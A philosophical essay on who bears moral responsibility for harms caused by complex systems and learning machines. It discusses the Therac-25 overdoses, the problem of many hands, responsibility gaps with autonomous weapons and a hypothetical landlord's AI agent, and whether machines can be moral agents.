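The Therac-25 accidents are a standard example of the problem of many hands. The machine, which treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays, overdosed six patients in the 1980s. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, installed eleven of them in North America. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits, letters and government records.

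*Medical Devices*, a later account based on theirs, describes an accident in Tyler, Texas. In March 1986 a man came in for his ninth treatment. The operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The machine started, then stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", with a reading that suggested he had received far too little radiation. It often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to continue. She couldn't see or hear him, because the audio monitor was broken and nobody had plugged in the video monitor. He died five months after the accident, and later simulations suggested he had received around a hundred times the prescribed dose.

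Many people had helped make this possible. One programmer had written the software over several years, with very little documentation. An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same error but injured nobody, because it had hardware interlocks that prevented unsafe operation. The company left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Its safety analysis ignored programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without explanation. The operator had been told in training that an overdose was virtually impossible.

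After the accident, the company's engineers couldn't reproduce the malfunction. The hospital's physicist says the company told him it knew of no other overdoses, although two other clinics had already contacted it about suspected ones. The hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April, and four days later the machine overdosed another patient.

Leveson and Turner think it is usually a serious mistake to attribute an accident to a single cause. Almost any accident can count as "human error", which explains very little. Blaming the software is no better, since it suggests that the only remedies are to make the software perfect or to use none. They also point out that fixing each bug as it was discovered did not make the machine safe.

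They wanted to prevent accidents, not assign blame, but their evidence helps show who is to blame. The operator has a good excuse because her training and the screen both misled her, while anyone at the company who knew about the earlier reports and denied them has no good excuse.

### How far blame can be sorted out

The political theorist Dennis Thompson introduced the phrase "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), a work about governments. He thinks investigators give up on holding individuals responsible too early. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson 2017) considers the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If it excuses one person, it excuses all the others too, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient action.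 Ignorance is often a poor excuse too. An executive may not have foreseen a particular blunder, but should have known that blunders of that kind were likely.

Even so, Thompson accepts that the blame we can fairly assign to individuals may look small beside the harm. Other philosophers make this gap part of the definition of the problem of many hands. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, by Ibo van de Poel and others, says that the problem arises when a collective can reasonably be held responsible for an outcome but none of its members can. Under this definition, the Therac-25 accidents would not count if someone at the company was individually to blame. The two definitions also call for different remedies. Better records may help an investigator who can't tell which people were at fault, but not one who has all the facts and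 finds that no individual was.

### 240 car chargers

Floridi (2012), in *Distributed Morality in an Information Society*, argues that many small actions, each morally neutral or negligible, can add up to a large good or evil one. Most of his examples are of good results. The Co-operative Bank in Britain, for instance, offered credit cards that gave a charity 25p for every £100 a customer spent, along with other small payments. Its Oxfam cards had raised £3 million by 2007.

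An invented example shows how harm can arise in the same way. A substation can supply up to 2,000 kilowatts (kW). Several hundred nearby homes each have an electric car and a program that decides when to charge it. No charger may draw more than 7 kW. The programs come from different companies and have no access to one another's schedules. One night a new tariff makes electricity cheapest at 1 a.m., and far more programs than usual schedule charging for that hour.

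| | Usual night | First night of the new tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Chargers running at 1 a.m. | 150 | 240 |
| Load from chargers, at 7 kW each | 1,050 kW | 1,680 kW |
| Everything else | 600 kW | 600 kW |
| Total | 1,650 kW | 2,280 kW |

The power fails, and a man whose breathing machine runs on mains electricity ends up in hospital, even though every program kept to its limit. With one charger fewer, the load would have been 2,273 kW, still enough to cause the failure. Preventing it would have taken 40 fewer chargers.

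Each charger still counts as a cause by something like Thompson's test, since it would have overloaded the substation if exactly 200 others had been running. But the owners were asleep and could not have known how many other programs would start charging at the same hour. If the company that set the tariff should have foreseen the overload, the failure was ordinary negligence. It is a distributed moral action only if nobody should have foreseen it, which is plausible the first time it happens but much less so the second time.

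### Faultless responsibility

Floridi (2016) argues in *Faultless responsibility* that traditional ethics overlooks such harms because it concentrates on intentions. If Alice intends one thing and Bob another, and their actions together cause a third, it doesn't follow that they intended the third. That is true, but people can also be responsible for harm they should have foreseen, even if they didn't intend it. Traditional accounts can therefore handle more of these cases than he suggests.

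His alternative begins with the patient, in this case the man in hospital. Floridi compares the options to judging the cook, the cooking or the cooked, and chooses the cooked. His procedure has five steps:

1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Treat every agent in the network as equally and fully responsible, whatever it intended.
4. Correct the outcome.
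5. Repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

The third step is only a default. An agent that can show it wasn't involved is exempt, and others may be responsible to different degrees. The agents can be people, programs or teams of both, as long as they meet his criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability.

Floridi takes the third step partly from back propagation, which calculates how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error so that training can adjust it accordingly. Different connections usually get different corrections, so this is a loose model for making everyone equally responsible. Equal treatment works for the chargers because they are alike. The load was 280 kW too high, so if each charger had drawn about 1.17 kW less, the total would have been 2,000 kW, and a car that needed five hours to charge would have needed six. This calculation shows how to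 prevent another failure, but not that each owner is fully responsible for putting a man in hospital.

The other model is strict legal liability, which doesn't require fault. Floridi calls it an inspiration rather than a template. He applies the idea to each individual agent, not to the network as a whole, and extends it from legal liability to moral responsibility. This is a large step, because someone can owe compensation without deserving blame. At one point Floridi says that agents who cause an outcome are therefore open to praise or blame for it, but he later says the purpose is to prevent evil, not to blame or punish. The later version is easier to defend because it brings faultless responsibility closer to accountability in the usual sense, where agents have to answer for the outcome and help to put it right. It also suits the programs in the network, since Floridi had earlier said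 that blaming them would be ridiculous.

He adds the idea of common knowledge from logic, which here means that everyone knows the rule, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. He hopes that agents who know they will all be responsible will restrain themselves and one another, so that the harm never happens.

### Three cyclists and four boats

Floridi illustrates the procedure with two rulings by the Dutch Supreme Court. Dutch law lets two cyclists ride side by side. In 1948, after a third cyclist had joined two others, the court held all three fully responsible because any of them could easily have ended the violation. A 1931 case involved a river where up to three boats could moor side by side. When a fourth joined them, the court held only the fourth responsible because moving would have been much harder for the others.

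These rulings give little support to responsibility without fault. A cyclist who sees a third rider pull up beside him and stays where he is does so knowingly. The three boats escaped responsibility even though the row of four could not have existed without them, so involvement alone can't rule out an exemption. In both cases the court looked at how easily each party could have corrected the situation.

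Floridi accepts this, and suggests that responsibility can sometimes be proportional to an agent's ability to avoid the harm. Under that rule, the car owners who were asleep would bear very little responsibility. Most would go to the companies that write the charging programs, which could add a random delay, and to the company that sets the tariff. This seems right, but it follows from the ordinary condition that people must have some control over what happens, and the default of holding everyone fully responsible adds little.

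### Whether this is fair to the blameless

Floridi admits that it can seem unfair to hold people responsible for something they didn't intend. His answer accepts this unfairness, on the grounds that some situations are tragic. He cites the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, who thought people could be responsible for the outcomes of their actions even when those outcomes were bad luck.

His other answer is that people will know the rule in advance. That helps cyclists, who can see one another, but a car owner could know the rule and still not know how many other cars were charging.

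*Taxing Meat* has a better answer, developed for antibiotic resistance, to which each person may contribute imperceptibly. It argues that people are responsible for contributing, not for the actual impact of their contribution, because contributing breaks a duty to do their fair share to prevent the harm. Suppose that after the first power cut, the electricity company asks owners to delay charging, and one of them ignores the request. He is partly to blame for a second power cut, even though his 7 kW made no difference. The argument justifies only a share of the blame, and only once there is a duty he could have known about.

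It is less clear who had a duty before the request. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that a random collection of people is not an entity that could be responsible in addition to its members. Van de Poel and his co-authors are more willing to speak of "occasional collections", whose members have no common aim but could reasonably be expected to organise to avoid harm. We might expect this of the owners or the companies that supply their programs after one power cut, but they had no reason to organise before it.

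### Whether anyone will act

Another objection is that people who share responsibility with hundreds of others may leave it to the others to act. Thompson warns that if everyone is responsible, "no one is likely to do anything about it". Floridi instead predicts that the more people will have to answer for an evil, the more likely some of them are to urge caution. He offers no evidence for this, and it presumably depends on whether those people can see the danger and influence the others.

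The Therac-25 case gives each of them some support. Leveson and Turner report that hospitals and other users found the problems and forced the manufacturer to respond, so it helped that the manufacturer wasn't solely responsible for safety. But *Medical Devices* gives much of the credit for understanding the software problems to one person, Fritz Hager, the Tyler hospital's physicist, whose job included investigating what the machine had done.

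Floridi worries more about excessive caution. Some cyclists may stop riding in pairs in case a third joins them, while reckless ones rely on others to be careful. He suggests incentives for taking reasonable risks, social pressure on the reckless, and extra responsibility for those who behave badly.

Thompson would instead appoint particular people to monitor how an organisation works and to make or recommend changes when they find a dangerous flaw. If they failed, everyone would know whom to blame, even if many others had contributed to the harm. These overseers would need to be independent and well informed, which is difficult because the best information often comes from colleagues inside the organisation. He concedes that his solution to the problem of many hands involves even more people, but their duties would be more precise. In the charger example, someone would be assigned to monitor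 the total load.

Jiang and Naumov (2025) study a related idea formally in *Higher-Order Responsibility*. Two factories each decide whether to pollute a river, and pollution from either will kill the fish. On their definition, a factory is responsible for the death only if it could have guaranteed that the fish survived. If the factories decide at the same time, neither could have guaranteed this, so neither is responsible. Neither is responsible if they decide in turn and the first one pollutes. But if the first had not polluted, the second could have saved the fish, and would have been responsible if it hadn't. The first factory is therefore responsible for the fact that neither factory is responsible for the death.

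The definition offers a neat way to criticise people who arrange matters so that nobody is held responsible, but it understates the first factory's responsibility. That factory polluted the river and killed the fish, and the fact that the other factory might have done so anyway does not excuse it.

### Matching responsibility to influence and foresight

Karpova (2025), in *Algorithmic Authority and Moral Responsibility*, proposes distributing responsibility for algorithmic decisions according to each party's influence, foresight and ability to intervene, rather than in equal shares as Floridi does. Developers may understand a program but not how others will use it, while regulators may have the power to stop it without understanding the technical details. She says she wants to describe responsibility more accurately, not dilute it, and to stop designers and deployers from leaving the blame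 with frontline users. By this standard, the Tyler operator would bear little responsibility and the Therac-25's manufacturer a great deal.

Her approach is fairer than Floridi's default, but it may assign very little responsibility to anyone. On the first night of the new tariff, no car owner had much influence, and perhaps nobody had much foresight. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* raises a similar problem for Nyholm's view of self-driving cars, arguing that blaming everyone a little may not add up to the appropriate amount of blame. Karpova could reply that the size of a harm doesn't determine how much blame there must be. Her account is also forward-looking, so after the first power cut she could assign clear duties to whoever could prevent another.

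Teams of AI agents make it harder to establish who had influence and foresight. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes systems in which one agent, the orchestrator, assigns tasks to others. The orchestrator is nominally in charge but has little access to the other agents' reasoning, while they control the details without having the wider context. The paper calls for a way to trace each agent's contribution through the chain of delegation. Such a record would help with the problem of many hands within one system, but less with the chargers, because none of their programs had delegated anything to another.

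## The responsibility gap, premise by premise

Even a complete record of what every person and program did may show that nobody was at fault. In the car charger case, this was because hundreds of contributions combined to produce the outcome. It can also happen with one owner and one machine, if the machine learns to do something nobody expected.

Suppose the landlord's AI agent keeps notes on past repairs and uses them to prioritise new ones. A tenant writes that she has had headaches for a week and that her boiler's flame has turned yellow. According to the notes, the plumber found nothing wrong on his last four visits to her, so the agent books him for the following week. The boiler is leaking carbon monoxide, which has no smell, and two days later she is in hospital. The landlord had told the agent to treat gas emergencies as urgent and had spent a month testing it with messages about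 the smell of gas, all of which it handled well. The developer had also run its own tests. Neither expected the agent to give the notes more weight than a warning sign.

Four claims about this case are all plausible:

1. Someone ought to be responsible for what happened to the tenant.
2. Nobody is responsible for a harm without enough control over it and enough foresight of it.
3. No human being had enough of either.
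4. Only human beings can be responsible.

If the last three claims are true, nobody is responsible, so the claim that someone is a fitting target of blame must be false. Philosophers who believe in responsibility gaps think the use of learning machines keeps producing cases like this. The first and last claims together amount to the human-traceability claim. The puzzle is that this claim conflicts with the ordinary conditions for blaming anyone.

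### Matthias on machines that keep learning

Matthias named the problem in 2004 in *The responsibility gap*, which examines how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. A manufacturer uses a manual to tell the operator what a device will do, and so passes control and responsibility to her. If a man burns down his house with a normal candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning after its sale disrupts this arrangement, because the manufacturer cannot describe in a manual exactly what it will do.

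One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but it could not have predicted this wait. In another example, an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO learns that it can save battery power by galloping, and runs into a child.

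Matthias argues that even a better engineer could not have removed all such mistakes, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. He thinks programmers have given up control in stages. They can read and correct every line of a conventional program, but they have to test a neural network because they can't read what it has learned. If the network keeps learning while in use, the tests go out of date. He concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be responsible for them, and that society can't realistically do without the machines.

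But Matthias also describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars and loses it down a hole in a sandstorm because radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive. He says that nobody is responsible for this and that society bears the loss. It is hard to see why the lift is different. Matthias warns that the gap threatens morality and the basis of liability law, but this assumes that someone ought to be responsible for the executive's wait. The injured child is a better example, although real dogs also knock children over without anyone being to blame.

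### Sparrow on killer robots

War gives a stronger reason to insist that someone be responsible. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow thinks that we treat our enemies "like vermin" if nobody accepts responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they died.

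He considers three candidates and rejects them all:

- *The programmer.* The programmer may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army took the risk. A machine that learns may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- *The commanding officer.* An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target. But an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, and the more it really does so, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choices.
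- *The machine.* We can hold something responsible only if we could punish it, and punishment requires suffering. We could damage the machine or dock its wages, but it would have to suffer in a way that moved us as human suffering does. If it turned out to be innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it.

A machine that met this last condition would be a moral person, and losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier. That would defeat the purpose of sending machines instead. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to remain more like child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but understand too little to be responsible. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

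Sparrow's case against blaming the officer depends on the principle that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This seems false. If a nightclub owner hires a doorman she knows to be violent, and he breaks a customer's jaw, both are to blame. A commander who sends armed children into a village is responsible for the deaths that follow, even if he couldn't have predicted whom they would shoot. Sparrow's argument is stronger when the officer had good reason to trust the weapon.

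### Punishment, explanation and prevention

People who worry about responsibility gaps are not all worried about the same thing. In 2016 Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, separated the question of who should compensate victims from the question of who deserves punishment. He thinks lawmakers can deal with compensation through insurance or liability without fault. Punishment is harder, and his argument about it runs roughly as follows:

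1. When an agent causes serious harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment.
2. As robots do more, they will cause more such harm.
3. Robots lack the mental capacities that would make them deserve punishment, and their makers often neither intended the harm nor were reckless or grossly negligent.
4. So people will often want to punish someone when nobody deserves it.

He supports the first premise with experiments in which people punished those who broke a group's norms even when doing so left them worse off. Other studies found that people who say they favour deterrence still tend to match punishment to guilt. He expects the resulting "retribution gap" to encourage scapegoating and weaken trust in the law. It may also give opponents of retributive punishment a chance to win support for other approaches.

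Danaher admits that a strict retributivist could deny there is any gap, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. On the retributivist's account, people want someone to be responsible, but that doesn't mean anyone ought to be. The tenant's family, for example, may want the landlord punished when he doesn't deserve it. This removes the contradiction between the four claims but leaves the practical problem of what to do about the family's anger.

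Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem differently:

- *Culpability.* Nobody is fit to be blamed, because the system was so hard to predict or control that everyone has a good excuse.
- *Moral accountability.* People can't explain their actions to one another. For example, a doctor can't tell her patient how a program arrived at his diagnosis.
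- *Public accountability.* Officials can't explain their decisions to the public, often because they have left the details to programmers and private companies. Some contractors who ran welfare systems for American states could not or would not explain the systems' mistakes.
- *Active responsibility.* The people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. An example is a manager who sincerely believes that reducing her product's harmful effects is not her job.

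Only the first of these is about blame, and it can occur without the others. If the agent's notes are clear, the landlord can tell the tenant why the plumber didn't come, whether or not anyone was at fault. Conversely, a company may be plainly to blame for an accident that none of its staff can explain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that bureaucracies have long produced such gaps, so learning machines are not the only cause.

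*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced by two more precise ones, one concerned with knowledge and the other with control. This distinction seems sensible because the two kinds of gap call for different remedies. With better records, an investigator might learn who was responsible, but the landlord would have no more control over his agent.

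### Accepting that nobody is to blame

One way to resolve the puzzle is to deny that someone ought to be responsible. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that we accept this if everyone took reasonable precautions. They would also accept blameless failures of autonomous machines, as long as the machines reduced overall risk, the risk to each person was as small as possible, and failures were as rare as technically feasible.

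Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable, but worry about who decides what is feasible. Engineers may honestly believe that they did all anyone could expect, while the rest of society reasonably expected more. In medical negligence cases, courts have moved away from relying only on expert opinion, partly because it may reflect the profession's interests. This is a good reason to let outsiders help set the standard, but it doesn't show that someone must be to blame when a machine that met the standard causes harm.

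Königs (2022) argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* that such gaps would do little damage even if they existed. Careless people would still be to blame, he argues, so they would still have a reason to take care. This is his reply to the fear that nobody will be careful if nobody can be blamed. He also argues that a weapon can spare civilians and avoid excessive force whether or not anyone is responsible for what it does. He suggests that a government could show respect for the dead by building monuments, or its commanders could do so by observing a minute's silence. He thinks saving one life matters more than sending a message of respect.

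His answer about incentives is convincing, but the grieving relatives in Sparrow's example would not learn from a minute's silence why anyone died. Königs could reply that relatives can get an explanation even if nobody is to blame. The army could say what the aircraft was supposed to do, what it did instead and what has changed since. If the relatives are owed this explanation, the gap that matters most to them is in accountability rather than culpability.

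### Finding human fault

Many critics instead reject the premise that no human had enough control or foresight. Königs gives the example of an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate its risks. She can't predict or control what it does on its journey, but she is to blame if it injures someone, because she should have taken more care before it left. He finds the same point in the work of Johannes Himmelreich and of Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer. He lists them, along with Tigard, among the philosophers who deny that responsibility gaps arise.

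Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also deny that there are responsibility gaps. They argue that either no one is to blame for a harm, or people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They think the real issue is whether autonomous machines are built to keep risk at a morally acceptable level.

The landlord is probably at fault by this reasoning. Carbon monoxide is a well-known danger of boilers, and he tested the agent only with messages about smells. He didn't have to foresee that the notes would cause the mistake, since he could have guarded against the danger without knowing how it would arise.

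Semler would criticise the landlord on different grounds. She argues that delegating moral decisions to AI systems is wrong even if the results are reliable, because it turns what should have been moral actions into mere behaviour. His decision could therefore be wrong without making him responsible for the tenant's injury. Her standard is also demanding, because a landlord who handled repair requests strictly in the order they arrived would not be judging each tenant's needs either.

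Suppose the landlord had also tested messages about carbon monoxide, and had fitted an alarm that failed. Königs challenges anyone who believes in responsibility gaps to name a kind of human behaviour that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but blameless with an autonomous one. There may be none. But Königs also reports a definition by Himmelreich that suggests a better way to describe the gap. Roughly, a gap arises when a machine does something for which nobody is responsible, although a person who did the same thing would be.

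If a human property manager had ignored the yellow flame because this tenant complained too often, we would blame him. The landlord gave that job to a machine, so nobody is now in the manager's position. A collapsing bridge is different because it has not taken over anyone's decision. Königs objects that whether a person would be responsible depends on the details of the imagined case. That is true, but the details here are ordinary enough for us to judge. Careful owners can therefore leave responsibility gaps, though fewer than Matthias and Sparrow suggest.

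Even when a human is at fault, the fault may be small compared with the harm. The landlord failed to complete a month of tests, and the tenant could have died. Danaher holds that ordinary negligence doesn't deserve retributive punishment, so the retribution gap can remain even after an investigator has found someone to criticise.

### Taking responsibility in advance

Another way to keep humans responsible is to relax the requirement of control. Floridi's faultless responsibility relaxes it for everyone in a network. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose relaxing it for one person of sufficiently high standing who accepts "blank check" responsibility for whatever a military robot does. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines more generally whether people could close such gaps simply by declaring that they take responsibility.

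A declaration of this kind could help the tenant. If the landlord had told his tenants that he would answer for everything the agent did, she would know whom to ask for an explanation and help. Calling on him would also be less unfair, because he had volunteered. He can take on accountability this way, and perhaps liability, but not blame for something beyond his control, just as confessing to a burglary he didn't commit wouldn't make him guilty of it.

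The roboticist Thomas Hellström suggests treating the makers of autonomous robots like military commanders, who can be responsible for what their troops do. Danaher sees some merit in this, because companies that knew the rule in advance would be more cautious about what they released. But he warns against making the standard too strict. After the Second World War, the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita was executed for crimes his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of what they were doing. Danaher also fears that severe rules could delay life-saving machines and would be hard to apply to a loose network of developers with nobody in charge.

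### Designing for meaningful human control

For Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, the better course is to prevent gaps by designing systems so that people keep "meaningful human control". Their account, which builds on earlier work by Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions:

- *Tracking.* The whole system, including its people and organisations as well as its machines, responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts.
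- *Tracing.* For each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design, development or use understands what it can and can't do. This person also knows that others may legitimately hold them responsible for it, and is able to live up to that role.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. A self-driving car in a dedicated lane with readable signs might track people's reasons well enough by itself. A person who approves every action may still lack meaningful control. Sparrow noted that combat may become too fast for human decisions, and that a pilot who decides whether to fire may rely completely on a computer's information about the target.

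The landlord's agent fails the tracking condition because its decision did not reflect that the landlord cared much more about his tenants' safety than about wasted visits from the plumber. It may also fail the tracing condition, if the landlord didn't know that the agent's notes could affect urgent cases and the developer didn't know what he was using it for. They could fix much of this easily. The developer could warn customers about the notes, and the software could show the landlord every health complaint that the agent had decided could wait. He would then have a real chance to notice the yellow flame.

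Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think making a system's workings transparent is not enough, because people may be able to explain a decision only after the harm is done. Transparency isn't always necessary either. A commander who knows that a weapon is unpredictable and uses it anyway can be to blame for the civilians it kills, even if nobody can explain its choice of target.

Their proposal is more useful before an accident than after one. If a system met both conditions, an investigator would know who might be responsible, although that person might still have taken all reasonable care. The people who released a system that didn't meet them may be at fault for doing so, if they could have known better. A company could also abuse the tracing condition by giving an employee a training course and the title of supervisor mainly to have someone to blame, so the condition must require that the person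 can actually do the job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some systems, including those that can reprogram themselves unpredictably, could not meet their conditions. Keeping meaningful human control would mean not using such systems.

### How much of the gap comes from human-centred assumptions

The remaining reply is to deny that only humans can be responsible. List does this, and explicitly presents his view as a challenge to anthropocentric assumptions in ethics. The replies differ in what they do to the human-traceability claim:

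| Reply | Claim it rejects | Does responsibility always lead back to humans? |
|---|---|---|
| Some harms are nobody's fault | Someone ought to be responsible | No |
| People can accept responsibility in advance | Responsibility requires control and foresight | Yes, if someone has accepted it |
| People were careless when they built or used the machine | No human had enough control or foresight | Only where someone was careless |
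| Engineers should design for meaningful human control | The same claim, for well-designed systems | This is the aim of the design |
| Machines can be responsible | Only humans can be responsible | No |

Giving up the human-only claim doesn't by itself close the gap, because the puzzle requires only that this particular machine can't be responsible. Sparrow, for example, accepts that a machine that could be punished would be responsible, but doubts that there will be one. Someone who agrees with List that responsible machines are possible may still think that the landlord's agent isn't one.

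The requirement of control and foresight is not especially human-centred either. It excuses the careful landlord who could not have known about the leak, and it would equally excuse a company or a machine in the same position.

The human standard matters to Sparrow's argument about punishment, because he requires a machine to suffer in ways that affect us as human suffering does. If responsibility depends only on understanding and control, as List thinks, a machine that felt nothing might be responsible, and Sparrow would find a gap only because he used the wrong test. But such a machine may not exist yet. Even Semler, who doesn't require consciousness, thinks current systems fall short. Human-centred assumptions therefore probably explain only a small part of the gap for today's machines.

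Semler's thesis also shows how a responsibility gap could arise with a non-human agent. She distinguishes agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents that can also be responsible for those actions. A future machine that was only the first kind of agent could wrong the tenant without being responsible for it, which would leave nobody to blame.

### What a responsible machine could give its victims

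Suppose a later version of the landlord's agent does meet List's conditions and makes the same mistake. The tenant now has someone to blame, but it is less clear what she gains from that.

She might get a better explanation from the agent than from a person. The agent might plainly admit that it had stopped taking her seriously, which a human manager could be too embarrassed to do. The explanation would be worth having only if the agent had acted on the reasons it gave. She might also get a better assurance about the future, since engineers could correct every copy of the agent, while a manager's promise to listen more carefully binds only him. Compensation would normally still come from the landlord or the developer.

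Punishment is more difficult. Sparrow imagines telling a victim's relative that a machine is suffering because nobody has oiled its gears, which would understandably not satisfy the relative. Danaher observes a similar dissatisfaction after the 2008 financial crisis, when people wanted individual bankers to suffer, not just the banks to pay fines. If the agent felt nothing, switching it off might protect other tenants, but it would not be punishment in Sparrow's sense.

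Many philosophers think victims aren't owed anyone's suffering, and if they are right, this matters less. But the tenant may want only for whoever ignored her message to be sorry. Semler thinks some roles are closed to machines without consciousness, and accepting blame from a victim may be one of them. A careful landlord could visit the tenant in hospital and be sorry about what had happened to her, even though it was not his fault. The agent could apologise but, like the care-home robot, would feel nothing.

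## Moral agency as a status people give, and how they blame machines

Some philosophers ask whether people should treat a machine as a moral agent, rather than whether it is one. An AI agent that feels nothing might still look very sorry. If its apology moved a tenant as much as a human manager's would have, these philosophers would say she could treat it as responsible without finding out what goes on inside it.

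### Judging by appearances

We blame people without first checking whether they have free will. Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, points out that in practice we go by what they say and do, and by imagining ourselves in their place. He thinks courts do much the same, since a jury can reconstruct a crime but can't look into the defendant's mind. He calls the agency we ascribe on this basis "virtual agency" and the responsibility that goes with it "virtual responsibility", and he applies both terms to humans as well as machines. If a robot appeared free, rational and morally sensitive, he would hold it responsible to the degree that it appeared so, whatever it was really like.

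On Coeckelbergh's account, people can't simply blame whatever they like, because he thinks we can read someone's behaviour well or badly. He also openly keeps the human standard, which he models on a free, self-conscious, rational person with moral imagination. He doubts that Floridi escapes human-centred thinking either, because people decide what counts as a "system".

In 2009 Coeckelbergh thought that every existing machine failed this test and that nobody was likely to build one that passed soon. Until then, he wanted users and designers to take the blame unless they could show they weren't responsible. Chatbots that apologise and seem to weigh reasons and change their minds may now pass the test for some users.

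Punishment would be virtual too, so a robot would only have to appear to suffer. Coeckelbergh notes that this could satisfy a desire for revenge without hurting anyone, but he fears it would make society less humane.

Coeckelbergh's account of courts is incomplete, because courts look behind appearances when they can. If a driver seemed alert but a blood test shows that someone had drugged him, a jury will judge him differently. Coeckelbergh could answer that the test result is just another appearance. But then an engineer's records of a robot are appearances too, and we can no longer ignore how the robot works inside.

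Designers decide how a machine appears, so in practice his rule could also let a company escape some blame by making its product look like a moral agent. He allows that a machine might share responsibility with people, which reduces this danger, but he doesn't say how to divide the responsibility.

### Deciding by the effects

Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, surveyed the debate and concluded that philosophers often mean different things by "moral agent". They also thought that settling the dispute between accounts like Johnson's and Floridi's would do little to help people dealing with actual machines. They suggested asking instead how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding one another responsible. The answer would depend on the value of the machine's work, the harm it could do, and how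 including it would affect people's relationships with one another. They suggested comparing very advanced machines to children, whom we treat as more responsible as they grow up.

This approach allows different answers for different practices. The landlord's tenants might be encouraged to ask his AI agent for its reasons, because this would often get a mistake corrected quickly. Letting them blame the agent might be a bad idea if the landlord then stopped checking its work.

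But good effects seem to be the wrong kind of reason for holding someone responsible. Behdadi and Munthe ask whether we should hold infants or people with grave intellectual disabilities responsible if doing so had social value. Most of us would say no because they couldn't have known better, which is a reason about their capacities. Capacities also influence the effects of blame. Blaming a machine can improve its behaviour only if the machine responds to blame, so we can't predict the effects without returning to some of the old questions. Behdadi and Munthe accept that the older arguments can still be useful here.

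They also identify a "demarcation problem". A criterion that excludes machines may also exclude some people who should be included, and one that includes all those people may also include machines that should be excluded. For example, requiring remorse might exclude some psychopaths, while requiring only the ability to follow an explanation might include many chatbots.

Joanna Bryson, who later defended the human-only claim with Schmitz, draws a firmer conclusion from a similar starting point. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2018), she treats ethics as the behaviour that maintains a society. Because people create both their machines and their moral rules, she thinks societies have to decide, rather than discover, whether machines should be moral agents. She accepts that we could build machines to be moral agents or patients, but thinks this would be undesirable, and concludes that we are obliged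 not to build AI to which we would have obligations.

This advice is most useful before anyone has built such a machine. If a company ignored the advice and built one that responded to moral reasons as well as an adult does, refusing to treat the machine as a moral agent might keep pressure on the company. But the machine could still be a moral agent, even if nobody should have built it.

### The guilty ladle

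Suppose people in a village fall ill every summer. They believe a copper ladle by the well poisons the water, so they put it on trial, find it guilty and bury it. But the ladle is harmless, and the illness comes from a leaking cesspit.

If being treated as a moral agent were enough to make something one, the ladle would be a moral agent. Coeckelbergh can avoid this result by saying that the villagers have misperceived the ladle, since it does nothing that resembles human action. Behdadi and Munthe can say that putting the ladle on trial does harm because it stops the villagers from looking for the cesspit. Bryson can add that a society won't maintain itself for long if it ignores its cesspits.

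Suppose somebody quietly repairs the cesspit, and the villagers keep putting a ladle on trial whenever anyone falls ill. Before the trials, they accused one another, which sometimes led to violence. The trials now have good effects, but the ladle still hasn't poisoned anyone.

People can make a banknote money by accepting it, but they can't make someone guilty that way, because guilt depends on what happened. The villagers can decide who or what may stand trial, but they can't make it true that the ladle poisoned the water. The landlord's AI agent, unlike the ladle, did help cause the tenant's injury. But whether it understood her message and acted on reasons are also questions of fact, which we can't settle by agreeing to treat it as responsible.

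### What makes a machine look like a moral agent

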